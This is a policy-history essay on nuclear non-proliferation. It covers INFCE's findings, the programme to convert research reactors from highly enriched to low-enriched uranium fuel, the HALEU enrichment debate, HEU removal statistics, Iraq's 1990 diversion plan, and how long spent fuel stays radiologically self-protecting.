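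The breeder group's conclusion deserves more suspicion. It estimated that the diversion risks of breeders were no greater than those of ordinary reactors with recycled plutonium, or even, in the long term, those of the once-through cycle. The qualifier "in the long term" matters because the radiation that protects spent fuel fades over time. For the first decades, that radiation is a barrier that reprocessing would remove, so NASAP's comparison is the better guide for that period.

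INFCE's forecasts of nuclear growth proved to be its least accurate findings. It projected 850 to 1,200 gigawatts of nuclear capacity outside the communist countries by 2000, while the Department of Energy's statisticians expected 550 to 750. The forecasts mattered because faster growth would use up uranium sooner and strengthen the case for breeders. *Nuclear proliferation and nuclear power*, an Oak Ridge review of both studies, identifies limited uranium resources as the main pressure on countries to adopt less proliferation-resistant fuel cycles. In 1980 Amory Lovins, Hunter Lovins and Leonard Ross dismissed the growth forecasts as "wishful thinking" in *Nuclear Power and Nuclear Bombs*, published in Foreign Affairs. The whole world had only about 350 gigawatts in 2000, so they were right that the forecasts were too high.

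### Two readings of the same result

The American and European governments could both accept that technical fixes were weak and still disagree about reprocessing. The European Commission concluded from INFCE that no single fuel cycle suited every country, so each should choose according to its energy needs as well as the proliferation risk. The Americans could answer that if nobody knew how to stop a state from using its own separated plutonium for weapons, this was a reason not to separate it yet.

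Gerard Smith, who had negotiated the Tokai compromise, told the final conference that the United States "can prudently defer moves implying a commitment to a 'plutonium economy'". INFCE's economic findings partly supported him. The participants agreed that countries could store spent fuel safely for long periods, that disposal without reprocessing looked realistic, and that recycling plutonium in ordinary reactors would save little money at best. They saw a stronger case for breeders, which could have a considerable advantage if their costs fell far enough.

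But the United States had not won the argument. Hanrahan reported that many people were claiming that the United States agreed with the passages favouring reprocessing, and he drafted a reply for the commissioners to use. *INFCE and US non-proliferation policy* (1980), an article in *Energy Policy*, discusses how far the outcome diverged from American policy. Other governments valued the discussion itself. Austria told the UN General Assembly's *53rd Plenary Meeting* (1980) that INFCE had been very useful in bringing supplier and consumer countries together.

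The institutional measures at the top of the European Commission's list were also the hardest to adopt, and the Commission warned against expecting easy political agreement on them. *Next steps after INFCE*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, argues that strict rules for releasing plutonium would probably need an international authority with real autonomy from governments to make the final decisions, but governments never created such an authority.

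Lower enrichment in research reactors was far easier to accept. INFCE listed it among its technical measures, and the European Commission also cited it as an example. Although it ranked in the lowest of the three categories, it required no new international institution, and no country's plans for nuclear electricity depended on keeping highly enriched uranium in its research reactors.

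## Converting research reactors to low-enriched fuel

In 1978, while INFCE was still meeting, the US Department of Energy began a programme to replace the highly enriched fuel in civilian research reactors. Engineers had to use uranium with a much smaller share of uranium-235 in cores designed for HEU, without making the reactors less useful to their users. Their success depended mostly on how much uranium they could fit into a thin metal fuel plate.

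### Why research reactors used HEU

A research reactor's main product is neutrons, and its performance depends on the neutron flux, the number that cross a given area each second. The National Academies report that flux rose almost a billionfold in the twenty years after the first reactor of 1942, and that HEU made much of this increase possible. A high flux requires releasing a lot of power in a small core, which takes many uranium-235 atoms in a small volume. The best reactors reached about 10<sup>15</sup> neutrons per square centimetre per second in the mid-1960s and have barely improved since, because coolant cannot carry away much more heat.

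Teaching reactors need far less flux than this, but some other work requires it. Testing how steel will behave after 60 years in a power station takes three years of irradiation even at twenty times the station's flux. Californium-252, which operators use to start up reactors, forms only when an atom captures several neutrons in quick succession. Only two research reactors make it, the High Flux Isotope Reactor (HFIR) in Tennessee and SM-3 in Russia.

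### What a conversion has to preserve

INFCE's participants agreed on criteria for judging whether a conversion was practical. Safety margins and fuel reliability should not fall, and any loss of performance or rise in operating costs should be marginal at most. The American programme adopted a similar test, partly because it needed reactor operators to cooperate.

According to the National Academies, this imposes three physical constraints:

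- The new fuel has to contain at least as much uranium-235 as the old, or the reactor will need refuelling more often.
- The fuel plates and the cooling channels between them should keep their shape, so that existing safety analyses remain valid.
- The core has to stay the same size, because the experiments and beam tubes around it cannot move.

A typical fuel plate has a core, called the "fuel meat", made of uranium compound particles in an aluminium matrix, with a sheet of aluminium alloy covering each side. If the plate must stay the same size, the manufacturer has to fit more uranium into the meat.

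### The density calculation

HEU research fuel is usually 93% uranium-235, and its LEU replacement is usually 19.75%. Supplying the same amount of uranium-235 therefore takes about 4.7 times as much uranium (93/19.75).

In practice it takes more. The extra uranium-238 absorbs neutrons, and so do some of the other elements in the fuel. Some operators also raise the reactor's power to recover lost flux, which uses up uranium-235 faster. The National Academies allow for these effects with a penalty factor of 1.2 to 2.0, depending on the reactor:

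LEU density needed = HEU density × 4.7 × (1.2 to 2.0)

Replacing each gram of uranium in the HEU fuel takes 5.6 to 9.4 grams in the low-enriched fuel. When the programme began, the densest HEU fuel in use was an aluminide, a compound of uranium and aluminium, with up to 1.7 grams of uranium per cubic centimetre of fuel meat. Replacing it at that density would take roughly 10 to 16 grams per cubic centimetre.

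The third column below reverses the calculation to show the limits of each new fuel. It gives the fuel's maximum density divided by 9.4 and by 5.6, assuming that the thickness of the fuel meat stays the same.

| LEU fuel | Maximum density (g of uranium per cm³) | Density of HEU fuel it could replace | Reactors it suits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aluminide | 2.3 | 0.2 to 0.4 | Those with lightly loaded fuel |
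| Silicide | 4.8 | 0.5 to 0.9 | Many medium-power reactors |
| Uranium-molybdenum particles | 8 to 8.5 | 0.9 to 1.5 | Most European high-performance reactors |
| Uranium-molybdenum foil | 15.9 | 1.7 to 2.8 | The remaining American and European ones |

Silicide, a compound of uranium and silicon, was the programme's main success. Operators used it to convert reactors in Japan (1994), France (1997), the Netherlands (2006), South Africa (2009) and Poland (2012). The widely used TRIGA reactors were easier to convert. Engineers raised the uranium density of their uranium-zirconium hydride fuel from only 0.5 grams per cubic centimetre to 3.7.

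Silicide fuel could not hold much more uranium. Particles can fill only 50 to 55% of the fuel meat before the plates become difficult to manufacture and more likely to fail, and a density of 6.5 grams of uranium per cubic centimeter would require 60%. Engineers therefore turned to uranium-molybdenum alloys, which they can disperse as particles in a matrix, as in older fuels, or use as a solid foil.

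The National Academies also estimated the enrichment each high-performance reactor would need with existing silicide fuel: about 25% for the reactor at the National Institute of Standards and Technology in Maryland, 45% for the University of Missouri's, and 50 to 60% for FRM-II in Munich. Providing the same amount of uranium-235 at 19.75% enrichment would require uranium densities of about 6, 11, and 12 to 15 grams per cubic centimeter, respectively. Alloy particles could therefore be enough for Maryland, but Missouri and Munich need the foil. These rough figures leave out heat removal and the distribution of power within the core.

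The FRM-II reactor opened in 2004 with HEU in the kind of high-density silicide fuel that the conversion programme had developed to replace HEU. A designer can use denser fuel to lower the enrichment without losing performance, or to build a more powerful neutron source at the same enrichment.

### Qualifying a new fuel

A regulator will not license a fuel until tests show that it survives the conditions in the reactor. Engineers make sample plates, irradiate them for six months to a year or longer, let them cool, and examine them in a shielded laboratory. One round of testing takes two to four years.

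The alloy particles looked promising at first, because small test plates held up well and so did full-sized plates at low power. In 2003, full-sized plates at higher power failed in two experiments because they swelled into pillow shapes, which could block the coolant. The alloy had reacted with the aluminium around it and left large voids. When researchers re-examined some of the small plates, they found early signs of the same reaction, but those plates had been too small to pillow.

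Adding silicon to the aluminium or coating the particles reduced the reaction. The improved plates lasted to about 4.5 × 10<sup>21</sup> fissions per cubic centimetre, nearly twice as far as the failed ones, but soon after that they began to swell quickly again. The plates would have to reach 6.8 × 10<sup>21</sup> to work in all four European high-performance reactors in the National Academies' comparison.

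The foil's aluminium covering peeled away in early tests, which engineers fixed by putting a thin layer of zirconium between the two. Later tests gave confidence that the foil could meet the American reactors' needs, but it remained difficult to make. The manufacturer has to roll the alloy together with the zirconium and then bond it to the aluminium under heat and pressure. HFIR's fuel is harder still to make because its plates are curved and the fuel in them varies in thickness. A 2014 estimate put the cost of making HFIR's LEU fuel 81% above that of its HEU fuel, while fuel for the Advanced Test Reactor (ATR) in Idaho would cost about the same as before.

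*Monolithic U-10Mo Fuel Development for U.S. High Performance Research Reactors* describes the foil as the intended fuel for five American reactors and a test facility. Using one fuel for all of them spreads the cost of the factory, but a single technical failure could delay all the conversions. In 2016 the National Academies expected the wait to convert high-performance reactors to last another 15 to 20 years. Engineers were still designing and testing fuel elements in June 2025, according to the programme of an American Nuclear Society (2025) conference.

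### From feasibility study to the return of old fuel

If a suitable fuel already exists, a conversion generally takes less than nine years. The programme's officials first persuade the operator and its government to consider converting the reactor. A feasibility study then models it with LEU. If the results are acceptable and the operator decides to go ahead, its engineers prepare detailed safety analyses and answer the regulator's questions. After the regulator grants a licence, the operator orders the fuel and begins loading it.

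Changing the fuel assembly is sometimes easier than reproducing it exactly. The operators of MIT's reactor agreed to give up the cooling fins on their fuel plates after calculations showed that removing them would have little effect on safety. At ATR, designers found they could move a neutron absorber out of the fuel plates, which made the plates simpler to manufacture.

Reactors that do not use fuel plates need different low-enriched fuels. *Advances in IGR Reactor Conversion Program* (National Nuclear Center of the Republic of Kazakhstan, 2026) reports that engineers have made full-scale experimental graphite blocks containing low-enriched uranium for Kazakhstan's IGR reactor and are now discussing how to produce them industrially.

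The American programme counts a reactor as converted once the first LEU assembly enters the core. At that point most of the core may still be HEU, and the site may hold older HEU fuel in storage. The risk of theft remains until that material leaves. The American take-back programme of 1996 gave many operators somewhere to send their spent fuel. In January 1997 the IAEA and the United States ran a training course on preparing such shipments, according to Argonne National Laboratory.

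### The performance penalty

The National Academies found that many reactors had converted to fuels with up to 4.8 grams of uranium per cubic centimetre without a significant effect on their performance. This finding is a general judgment, not a set of before-and-after measurements, and it partly reflects which reactors had converted. A conversion was supposed to go ahead only if the expected performance loss was marginal, so the reactors likely to lose the most had not yet converted.

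The penalty is easier to see in those reactors. Under their conversion plans, Missouri and HFIR would both run at higher power to make up for the weaker performance of LEU. This can restore the neutron flux, but it uses more fuel and puts more heat into the plates.

The National Academies proposed that high-performance reactors use existing silicide fuel at the lowest workable enrichment, mostly 30 to 45%, until the new fuels were ready. By a simple measure that accounts for reactors needing more fuel at lower enrichment, 45% fuel is about 40% less attractive for weapons than 93% fuel, and 20% fuel is almost 70% less attractive. The committee thought most of these reactors could switch within about five years, which would avoid shipping more than three tons of weapon-grade uranium over 17 years.

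Operators had reason to dislike the interim fuel, since they might have to convert twice, and governments could see it as a retreat from the 20% limit. But waiting would also prolong the use of weapon-grade fuel, which most of these reactors could have stopped using around 2021 on the committee's schedule.

### Targets for medical isotopes

Research reactors can also use HEU in targets for producing medical isotopes. More than 80% of diagnostic procedures in nuclear medicine use technetium-99m, which comes from the decay of molybdenum-99. Molybdenum-99 decays within days, so hospitals need a constant supply. Producers commonly place small uranium targets in a reactor, where some of the uranium-235 splits to form molybdenum-99, and then dissolve the targets to extract it.

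A site that irradiates HEU targets keeps receiving weapons-usable uranium even after its reactor switches to LEU fuel. The conversion programme therefore also developed ways of producing radioisotopes from LEU targets, according to Argonne National Laboratory. As with fuel, an LEU target needs about 4.7 times as much uranium to hold the same amount of uranium-235, so the producer has to make the target denser or process more material for each dose. Absorption in uranium-238 should matter less than in fuel, because the reactor supplies the neutrons and the target does not have to sustain a chain reaction.

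### Where the 20% line comes from

Designers of both fuel and targets aim for enrichment just below 20%. The figure is a convention, but the trade-off between enrichment and plutonium output gives it some technical support. The National Academies cite analyses in which the combined value of a reactor's uranium and plutonium to a weapon-maker is lowest around 20%. A state with its own enrichment plant could still enrich LEU to weapon grade fairly quickly, so conversion protects better against thieves than against such a state.

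The 20% line was also a political compromise, as Kemp, Lyman and colleagues (2024) describe in *Science*. In 1954 the US Atomic Energy Commission concluded that uranium enriched below 10% could not be used in weapons in any quantity, but that uranium enriched to between 10 and 20% had "weapon significance" if there was enough of it. The commission still allowed exports of uranium enriched up to 20%, partly because reactors using less enriched fuel would cost more, but only in quantities too small to have that significance.

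Later American rules dropped the condition on quantity. After a study in the mid-1960s, the commission exempted any amount of uranium enriched below 20% from its domestic security rules for weapons-usable material, and its successor adopted the same threshold in 1979. The reasons remain classified. Kemp and colleagues suggest that officials saw little danger in the small amounts at research reactors and expected plutonium, a much more attractive weapons material, to become the main reactor fuel.

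### The dispute over HALEU

Many new power reactor designs use far more HALEU than research reactors ever did. Lyman (2025), in *Development of a Category I Quantity for High-Assay Low-Enriched Uranium*, puts the amounts at hundreds of kilograms to tens of tonnes. Kemp and colleagues argued that a single reactor might hold enough for a weapon, and that the old exemption no longer made sense. They recommended limiting power reactor fuel to less than 10 to 12% uranium-235. If reactors kept using higher enrichments, they recommended that operators protect large quantities as Category I material, the class that includes comparable amounts of HEU and plutonium. Category I security must prevent theft, while the present Category II rules aim to detect it early. They also asked weapons laboratory experts to reassess the issue, with independent peer review.

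The American Nuclear Society (2024) replied in an open letter that research reactors had used HALEU for more than 60 years with no evidence of attempted diversion. This is a good record, but it comes mostly from reactors with small amounts of fuel, and Kemp and colleagues were worried about large amounts. The society had a stronger case against the article's claim that countries with HALEU would be "only days away from a bomb". Even for HEU metal, the IAEA's estimate of 7 to 10 days assumes that a state has prepared everything else in advance. The society also opposed any unilateral American change to a threshold that other countries share, and complained that Kemp and colleagues had proposed a limit before the review they asked for had taken place.

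The two sides also disagree about how much a lower enrichment limit would affect the nuclear industry. Kemp and colleagues thought many reactor designs could go ahead with only modest economic consequences. Cosgrove and Read (2024), in *On the practicalities of producing a nuclear weapon using high-assay low-enriched uranium*, expected a "real and meaningful" effect on nuclear technology and wanted a proper comparison of risks and benefits. This matters most for very small reactors because, as Kemp and colleagues acknowledge, some of them use neutrons so inefficiently that they need HALEU just to start up.

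Both sides wanted the government to assess the risk. In *NNSA Administrator Jill Hruby Issues Statement on Understanding and Assessing the Risks*, Hruby (2025) announced that the National Nuclear Security Administration, the Department of Energy agency responsible for weapons and non-proliferation, was finalising plans to commission a National Academies report. She said that the risk depended on the type of reactor and on the enrichment, quantity and form of its fuel. This is closer to the reasoning of 1954 than relying on a single enrichment percentage is. No public version of the study seems to have appeared, and Hruby noted that such reports are largely classified.

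Regulators have moved towards stronger protection without changing the enrichment limit. In June 2026 the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (2026) proposed a broad revision of its security rules. Union of Concerned Scientists' *US Nuclear Power Plant Vulnerability to Terrorism Exacerbated by Sweeping Proposed Changes*, apparently about the same proposal, criticises most of it but welcomes a provision that would make owners of HALEU guard it more heavily against theft. The praise comes from the organisation that employs Lyman, a leading advocate of the change. The rule would apply only to American facilities, so it would not stop a foreign government from using its own HALEU for weapons. The IAEA still classes HALEU as indirect-use material.

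## What the research reactor conversion programme achieved

In late 2025 Kyoto University finished converting its critical assembly, KUCA, a very low-power reactor used for physics experiments and training. NNSA's *111th reactor conversion advances nuclear nonproliferation and innovation in partnership with Japan* (2025) counts it as the 111th reactor that the Department of Energy has converted or verified as shut down since 1978. Outside Russia, most reactors that once depended on imported HEU no longer use it, and several tonnes of HEU have been removed from civilian sites. But the programme is many years late, and a few powerful reactors still run on HEU and account for most of the yearly consumption.

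### What the count includes

A reactor can stop using HEU either by converting, which lets it keep operating, or by closing. The National Academies found that very few closures resulted from efforts to reduce HEU use. Operators closed reactors because computer simulations had made them obsolete, because they had run out of work, or to save money.

By spring 2016, 68 reactors and one isotope plant had been converted and 26 closures had been verified, according to Physics Today's *Reactor conversions need time, not more money* (2016). World Nuclear News' *IAEA highlights work to convert research reactors* reports a slightly higher IAEA count of 71 conversions and 28 closures, with 72 reactors still using HEU. If the two agencies counted the same reactors, between 71 and 83 of the 111 were conversions and the rest were closures.

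The balance shifted around 2009, as the National Academies' figures show:

| Years | Converted | Shut down |
|---|---|---|
| 2004 to 2008 | 18 | 6 |
| 2009 to 2014 | 9 | 17 |

These figures are slightly uncertain because the committee's text gives 19 closures for the second period, while the table lists 17. Seven of those 17 were in Russia, including two reactors on the icebreaker *Rossiya*. By 2009 most of the reactors that could use existing LEU fuels had already switched. Before 2004 the programme did not include closures in its totals, so part of the apparent acceleration after that year comes from this change in counting.

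A reactor can also enter the count years before its HEU is removed. The University of Michigan's Ford reactor was added in 1981, but its spent HEU stayed on the site until October 1987. Fuel can remain at closed reactors much longer. Venezuela shut its RV-1 reactor in 1991 and most of the used fuel left in 1999, but Exchange Monitor's *Morning Briefing* (2026) reports that 20 British-made assemblies remained until an American team collected them in 2026.

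The National Academies asked the Department of Energy to report conversions, closures and the HEU left at reactor sites separately. Ten years later, the department's *Defense Nuclear Nonproliferation FY 2027 Congressional Justification* still gives a single total of 111 facilities, which also includes isotope plants. It does report that all the major producers of molybdenum-99 have stopped using HEU, which is a clear success.

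Converting a single facility can take a lot of work. Engineers from Japan, the United States, South Korea and France spent about a decade on KUCA, where two of the three cores needed a new uranium-molybdenum fuel. The facility had paused operations in 2021 and was still waiting for the Japanese regulator's permission to restart when NNSA announced the conversion.

### Why operators agreed

Conversion meant extra work for operators, with little scientific benefit. The United States could still persuade many of them because it supplied their fuel.

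In 1992 Congress wrote this leverage into law. The Schumer Amendment, part of that year's Energy Policy Act, barred the Nuclear Regulatory Commission from licensing exports of HEU for research reactors unless three conditions held:

- No LEU fuel or target would work in the reactor.
- The recipient had promised to switch to LEU once a suitable fuel or target existed.
- The United States was actively developing one.

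An operator who wanted more HEU therefore had to commit to giving it up. The third condition also put pressure on the American government, which could not keep exporting HEU to a reactor without working on a replacement fuel.

The law bound only American suppliers, so the builders of FRM-II, a new reactor in Munich, could obtain HEU from Russia. Supplier leverage works best when suppliers agree, as they often did on reactors abroad. According to Physics Today, Russia converted all the research reactors it had installed outside the former Soviet Union.

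Fuel take-back was the other main incentive to convert. Spent fuel is expensive to store and hard to dispose of, especially for a university or a country with no nuclear power industry. The National Academies say the United States set up its return programme partly to encourage conversion. By 2016 all the reactors in the main American-origin part of that programme had converted or planned to do so before it ended.

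Funding also mattered. A 1986 rule required American university reactors to convert once suitable fuel existed, but only if the federal government paid. The Department of Energy's *Defense Nuclear Nonproliferation FY 2026 Congressional Justification* describes offering replacement LEU or other incentives to countries below the high-income level in return for giving up weapons-usable material. The United States also paid for conversion work in Russia while the two countries cooperated.

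These inducements worked less well on the most powerful reactors, because no suitable LEU fuel existed for them. The Schumer Amendment therefore entitled their foreign operators to keep receiving HEU as long as the other conditions were met.

### Missed deadlines

In 2009 the programme expected to convert the remaining 125 reactors by 2018. It planned to qualify the particle form of uranium-molybdenum fuel by 2010 and the foil by 2011. By 2016 the completion date had moved to 2035 and the date for qualifying the foil to 2022.

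Part of the delay arose because the programme grew from 129 reactors in 2009 to 200 in 2014. It grew partly because the National Academies had recommended including defence-related reactors. Failed fuel tests and manufacturing problems caused most of the rest of the delay.

Officials and critics disagreed about whether better management would have helped. Peter Hanlon of the NNSA told Physics Today that irradiation tests take a set time, so more money would not speed them up. Alan Kuperman of the University of Texas partly blamed past mismanagement, since the department had spent years on fuels that no one could manufacture. Both can be right, because nobody can hurry a test that takes two to four years, but a poor choice of fuel means repeating it. The National Academies' findings support Kuperman. Fuel manufacturers had little involvement while scientists developed the foil, and the committee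 thought better risk management would probably have shortened the delay.

In 2016 the NNSA hoped to convert another 61 facilities by 2035. Halfway through that period, it has added 16 to its count, including closures, or about a quarter of the 61.

Of the six American high-performance reactors in the programme, two are at Idaho and one each is at MIT, the University of Missouri, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) and Oak Ridge. Under the 2016 schedule, the Missouri reactor would convert first, in 2026, and Oak Ridge's HFIR last, in 2032. Independent reviewers had already identified the long timetable as the programme's greatest risk, because nobody could guarantee political support and funding for that long.

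In June 2025 the Department of Energy proposed to end conversion work on all six reactors and use the money for "higher priority national security work". It asked for $63.4 million for reactor conversion and uranium supply, down from $143.2 million the year before, and said the decrease was due to this decision. The work on the six reactors was therefore costing roughly $80 million a year. Ending it might also have made it harder to license HEU exports to Europe, because of the Schumer Amendment's third condition.

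Congress kept the budget at about $143 million. The Department of Energy now plans to spend the extra money on the American reactors through fiscal year 2027. NRC's *Closed Meeting with DOE NNSA on HEU to LEU Conversion* (2026) lists two days of talks between the two agencies in June 2026 about the MIT, NIST and Missouri reactors. The agenda included methods for qualifying the new fuel and the capacity to manufacture it, so Missouri was not about to convert on the 2016 schedule.

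Two more American facilities were outside the 2016 schedule. One was a General Electric test reactor in California, whose owner had just begun talks with the NNSA. The other was TREAT in Idaho, which tests fuel under accident conditions and was to convert once a suitable fuel existed.

In Europe, Belgium's BR2 and the neutron source at the Institut Laue-Langevin in France were the last foreign reactors running on American HEU in 2016. The NNSA expected both to convert by 2035. FRM-II, which ran on Russian HEU, was also waiting for denser fuel.

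The NNSA's priorities have also shifted. The Congressional Research Service's *National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA) FY2027 Budget and Policy Issues* (2026) reports a requested 19% cut to the office that handles conversion. The agency's head said the office would concentrate on producing HALEU, removing HEU from other countries and managing surplus plutonium. He did not list reactor conversion, although the budget request still includes some.

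### Russia

The programme's largest gap is in Russia. Physics Today counted 41 reactors there that used HEU, which would be more than half of the 72 the IAEA counted. Nuclear Engineering International, a trade magazine summarising the same National Academies report, puts the Russian share at more than 40%. The two figures are probably based on different lists.

Most of these reactors could have switched fairly easily to fuel that already existed or was close to approval, but the Russian government did not consider conversion a priority. American and Russian scientists jointly studied several reactors and converted one, Argus, in 2014. They planned to convert four more, but relations worsened after Russia annexed Crimea that year, and the two governments agreed to end the American funding.

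Fuel returns continued slightly longer than conversions. In December 2014, the United States and Russia moved 37.3 kg of HEU from Kazakhstan to Russia. Russia was willing to convert its customers' reactors and take back their fuel, which supported its export business, but it had no similar commercial reason to convert its own reactors. The National Academies suggested using Russia's interest in exports to keep some cooperation going. In its 2027 budget request, the Department of Energy describes Russia as a threat and does not propose to resume joint conversions.

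Many of the Russian facilities are critical assemblies, whose fuel never becomes radioactive enough to deter a thief. Some of these assemblies store large amounts of it.

North Korea has refused to discuss conversion. Experts at a joint meeting of the IAEA and the National Academies could not say how many civilian research reactors the country had.

### A new American reactor that uses HEU

The Department of Energy is also creating new civilian demand for HEU. It is building the Molten Chloride Reactor Experiment at Idaho National Laboratory with Southern Company and TerraPower, to test a reactor with fuel dissolved in liquid salt. According to Physics Today's *DOE plans bomb-grade uranium fuel for Idaho reactor* (2023), the experiment would use more than 600 kg of weapons-grade HEU and run for six months at 200 kilowatts.

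Idaho National Laboratory delivered the first batch of fuel salt in September 2025. Nuclear News' *INL makes first fuel for Molten Chloride Reactor Experiment* (2025) reports that the reactor needs 72 to 75 batches to start up and that the laboratory planned four more by March 2026.

The planned load contains more than 20 significant quantities of HEU and is about 40 times the 15 kg of weapons-usable material that the department aims to remove from other countries, or confirm as disposed of, in fiscal year 2027. The direct danger is much smaller than this comparison suggests, because the United States already has nuclear weapons and the Idaho facility is a guarded government site. The precedent is more worrying, because American officials have for decades told foreign scientists to accept extra work, and sometimes weaker performance, to avoid HEU. A foreign government that wants HEU for its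 own experiment can now cite the Idaho experiment in its defence.

### What conversion would have denied Iraq

Iraq is the best test of what conversion can prevent, because its government tried to make a bomb from research reactor fuel. Iraq belonged to the Non-Proliferation Treaty, and the fuel was under IAEA inspection. In *Iraq's Programs to Make Highly Enriched Uranium and Plutonium for Nuclear Weapons*, Albright (1997) reconstructs the plan from Iraqi documents, interviews and his own part in the inspections.

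Iraq invaded Kuwait on 2 August 1990. In mid-August, Iraqi leaders ordered engineers to extract the HEU from the French- and Soviet-supplied fuel at the Tuwaitha research centre, enrich some of it further, and build a weapon within six months. NTI, an American nuclear security non-profit, cites an IAEA estimate that the plan could have yielded about 25 kg of HEU. This was slightly less than one significant quantity, because not all of it was uranium-235, but it might have been enough for one weapon.

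IAEA inspectors visited Tuwaitha twice a year. The Middle East Policy Council's *How Saddam Almost Built His Bomb* reports that Iraq intended to divert the fuel just after the routine inspection of November 1990 and have the uranium ready for a weapon by April 1991. The next routine inspection might have come only after the uranium was ready.

The work fell behind schedule. According to a history published by the Federation of American Scientists, Iraq had already irradiated much of the HEU, which made it hard to extract quickly. Engineers were ready to start recovering uranium from the Soviet-supplied reactor's fuel in January 1991, when allied bombing stopped the project. Albright thinks Iraq could not have finished an explosive device before the summer or the end of that year, and would have needed much longer to make one that fitted on a missile.

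If the reactors had used LEU, Iraq would have needed a working enrichment plant first, and it did not have one. Its main plant, at Al Tarmiya, used magnets to separate the isotopes and was at least a year behind schedule. Even starting with LEU, Iraq did not expect the first 15 kg of weapon-grade uranium before 1992. With natural uranium, it would have taken until 1993 or later. The centrifuge programme was also a few years from producing useful amounts.

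Conversion would therefore have closed the fastest route and delayed Iraq by at least several months, and probably by years, given the problems at Al Tarmiya. But it would not have ended the weapons programme. LEU would still have helped Iraq. Its engineers estimated that feeding a plant with uranium enriched to only 2.5% would raise the plant's output from 15 kg a year to 40 or 50 kg. A state with reliable centrifuges would have lost much less time.

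Conversion also needs the host country's agreement. Iraq turned down France's offer of a low-enriched fuel called Caramel for the Osirak reactor, which Israel bombed in 1981. The states most likely to misuse HEU may be the ones that insist on having it, so suppliers have to be willing to refuse to provide it.

After the war the UN Security Council forced Iraq to give up the material, and the IAEA later reported that all the weapons-usable reactor fuel had left the country. Removing the fuel gave much stronger protection than inspecting it had, because Iraq could no longer plan a diversion around the inspectors' visits.

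### Kilograms removed and countries cleared

Governments usually measure their progress by the kilograms they remove and the countries they clear of HEU. The National Academies give these figures for the removal programmes:

| Material | Removed by the end of 2014 | Still planned in 2016 |
|---|---|---|
| HEU of American origin | 1,264 kg | 447 kg by 2019 |
| HEU of Russian origin | 2,121 kg | 404 kg by 2020 |
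| Other HEU, and plutonium | 1,825 kg | 1,431 kg by 2022 |

The total is about 5.2 tonnes. The IAEA's figure of almost 3,500 kg is close to the sum of the first two rows, so it probably leaves out most of the third.

The 5.2 tonnes equals about a twelfth of the remaining civilian stock of some 60 tons and less than half a percent of the world's HEU, including military stocks. The United States alone had set aside 20 tonnes for civilian research reactors. GAO's *Nuclear Fuel* (2026) confirms that the NNSA still supplies HEU to some reactors at home and abroad. Military disarmament eliminated far more HEU. Between 1993 and 2013, Russia diluted 500 tonnes from its weapons programme into power reactor fuel for the United States.

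But tonnage is a poor measure of danger. Iraq's 25 kg would have been about half a percent of the 5.2 tonnes, and it might have been enough for a bomb. A kilogram of fresh HEU at a poorly guarded university is also a greater risk than a kilogram of old spent fuel at a weapons laboratory, though both add the same amount to the total.

Counting cleared countries has the opposite problem, because it gives a country with little HEU the same weight as one with a lot. Venezuela was cleared by removing about 13.5 kg of uranium, according to the American Nuclear Society's *NNSA removes HEU from legacy Venezuelan research reactor*. Russia, with dozens of HEU reactors, also counts as only one country. Still, only complete removal ensures that nobody can steal or seize civilian HEU in a country. Libya's last HEU left in 2009, two years before its civil war, and Ukraine's left in 2012, ten years before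 the full-scale Russian invasion. Nobody knows what would have happened to the material otherwise, but neither government had to guard it during a war.

Russia and the United States together have between half and two-thirds of the remaining reactors, depending on which Russian figure is right. Both countries have large military stocks and no reason to divert civilian fuel, so the main danger there is theft. The programme has probably reduced the risk of diversion by states without nuclear weapons more than its tonnage suggests, but it has done much less to prevent theft in Russia.

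A better measure would count the sites that hold enough HEU for a weapon and account for how radioactive and how well guarded the material is. The National Academies recommended publishing at least the total amount of HEU left at reactor sites, but acknowledged that governments would be reluctant to reveal the details.

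## Radiation as a barrier, and how it weakens with time

Security rules are looser for nuclear fuel that a reactor has irradiated. Regulators call such fuel self-protecting, because anyone who handles it without heavy shielding risks a lethal dose of radiation. Most of that radiation comes from fission products, which decay over decades. The plutonium-239 in the fuel, which can be used in weapons, has a half-life of about 24,000 years, so it far outlasts that radiation.

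### Where the threshold comes from

The rem is a unit of radiation dose to the body. For the gamma rays from spent fuel, one rem equals one rad, the unit of absorbed dose. American regulators treat material as self-protecting if it gives off more than 100 rem per hour at about one metre without shielding and its weapons-usable part cannot be readily separated from the rest.

The figure dates back at least to 1975, when the IAEA included it in its security recommendations, according to *Improving RR Security* (Dalnoki-Veress, 2009). *Used Fuel Storage Security* (Durán, Garrett and Garrett, 2010) explains the reasoning behind the Department of Energy's version, which appears in a 1995 guide. When the department drew up its safeguards categories, experts generally expected a dose somewhere between 250 and 450 rem to kill half of the people exposed to it. The department took the midpoint, 350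 rem, and decided that self-protecting material should deliver it within three hours. That is about 117 rem per hour, which the department rounded to 100.

Fuel above the radiation threshold needs less security, and the IAEA recommendations place it one protection category lower. More than 5 kg of fresh HEU belongs in Category I but moves to Category II once its radiation exceeds the threshold. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission does not consider commercial spent fuel an attractive target for theft, so its rules for storage sites concentrate on sabotage.

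### How long the radiation lasts

In the first years after fuel leaves a reactor, its short-lived fission products die away and the dose rate drops quickly. Lloyd, Sheaffer and Sutcliffe (1994), in *Dose rate estimates from irradiated light-water-reactor fuel assemblies in air*, calculated that after 15 years it is about a tenth of what it was after one year. Between about 5 and 100 years, caesium-137 produces most of the dose. Its half-life is 30 years, so the time left above the threshold is:

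years left = 30 × log<sub>2</sub>(D/100)

D is the present dose rate in rem per hour at one metre, and the logarithm is the number of times that rate can halve before reaching 100. For an assembly at 1,000 rem per hour, that is 3.3 halvings, which take about a century.

The National Academies' *Evaluating Pu Disposition Forms Against the Standard* (2000) gives typical dose rates for 30-year-old fuel. An assembly from a pressurised-water reactor, the most common type of power reactor, emits about 800 rem per hour at one metre, and one from a boiling-water reactor emits about 500. By the formula, the first would fall below the threshold after another 90 years, at an age of about 120, and the second after another 70 years, at about 100.

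Durán and colleagues, at Sandia and Pacific Northwest National Laboratories, extended the 1994 calculation to 200 years and reached similar results. Fuel from boiling-water reactors fell below the threshold after about 100 years, and fuel from pressurised-water reactors after 120 to 150. More heavily used fuel stayed above the threshold longer.

These results were preliminary. When the team recalculated the dose rates with newer methods, the rates were about half as high, and the team could explain only part of the difference. Halving the dose rate shortens the period of self-protection by 30 years, so boiling-water fuel might lose it after about 70 years. Designers can also gain only a limited amount by making fuel more radioactive, since doubling the caesium adds just 30 years.

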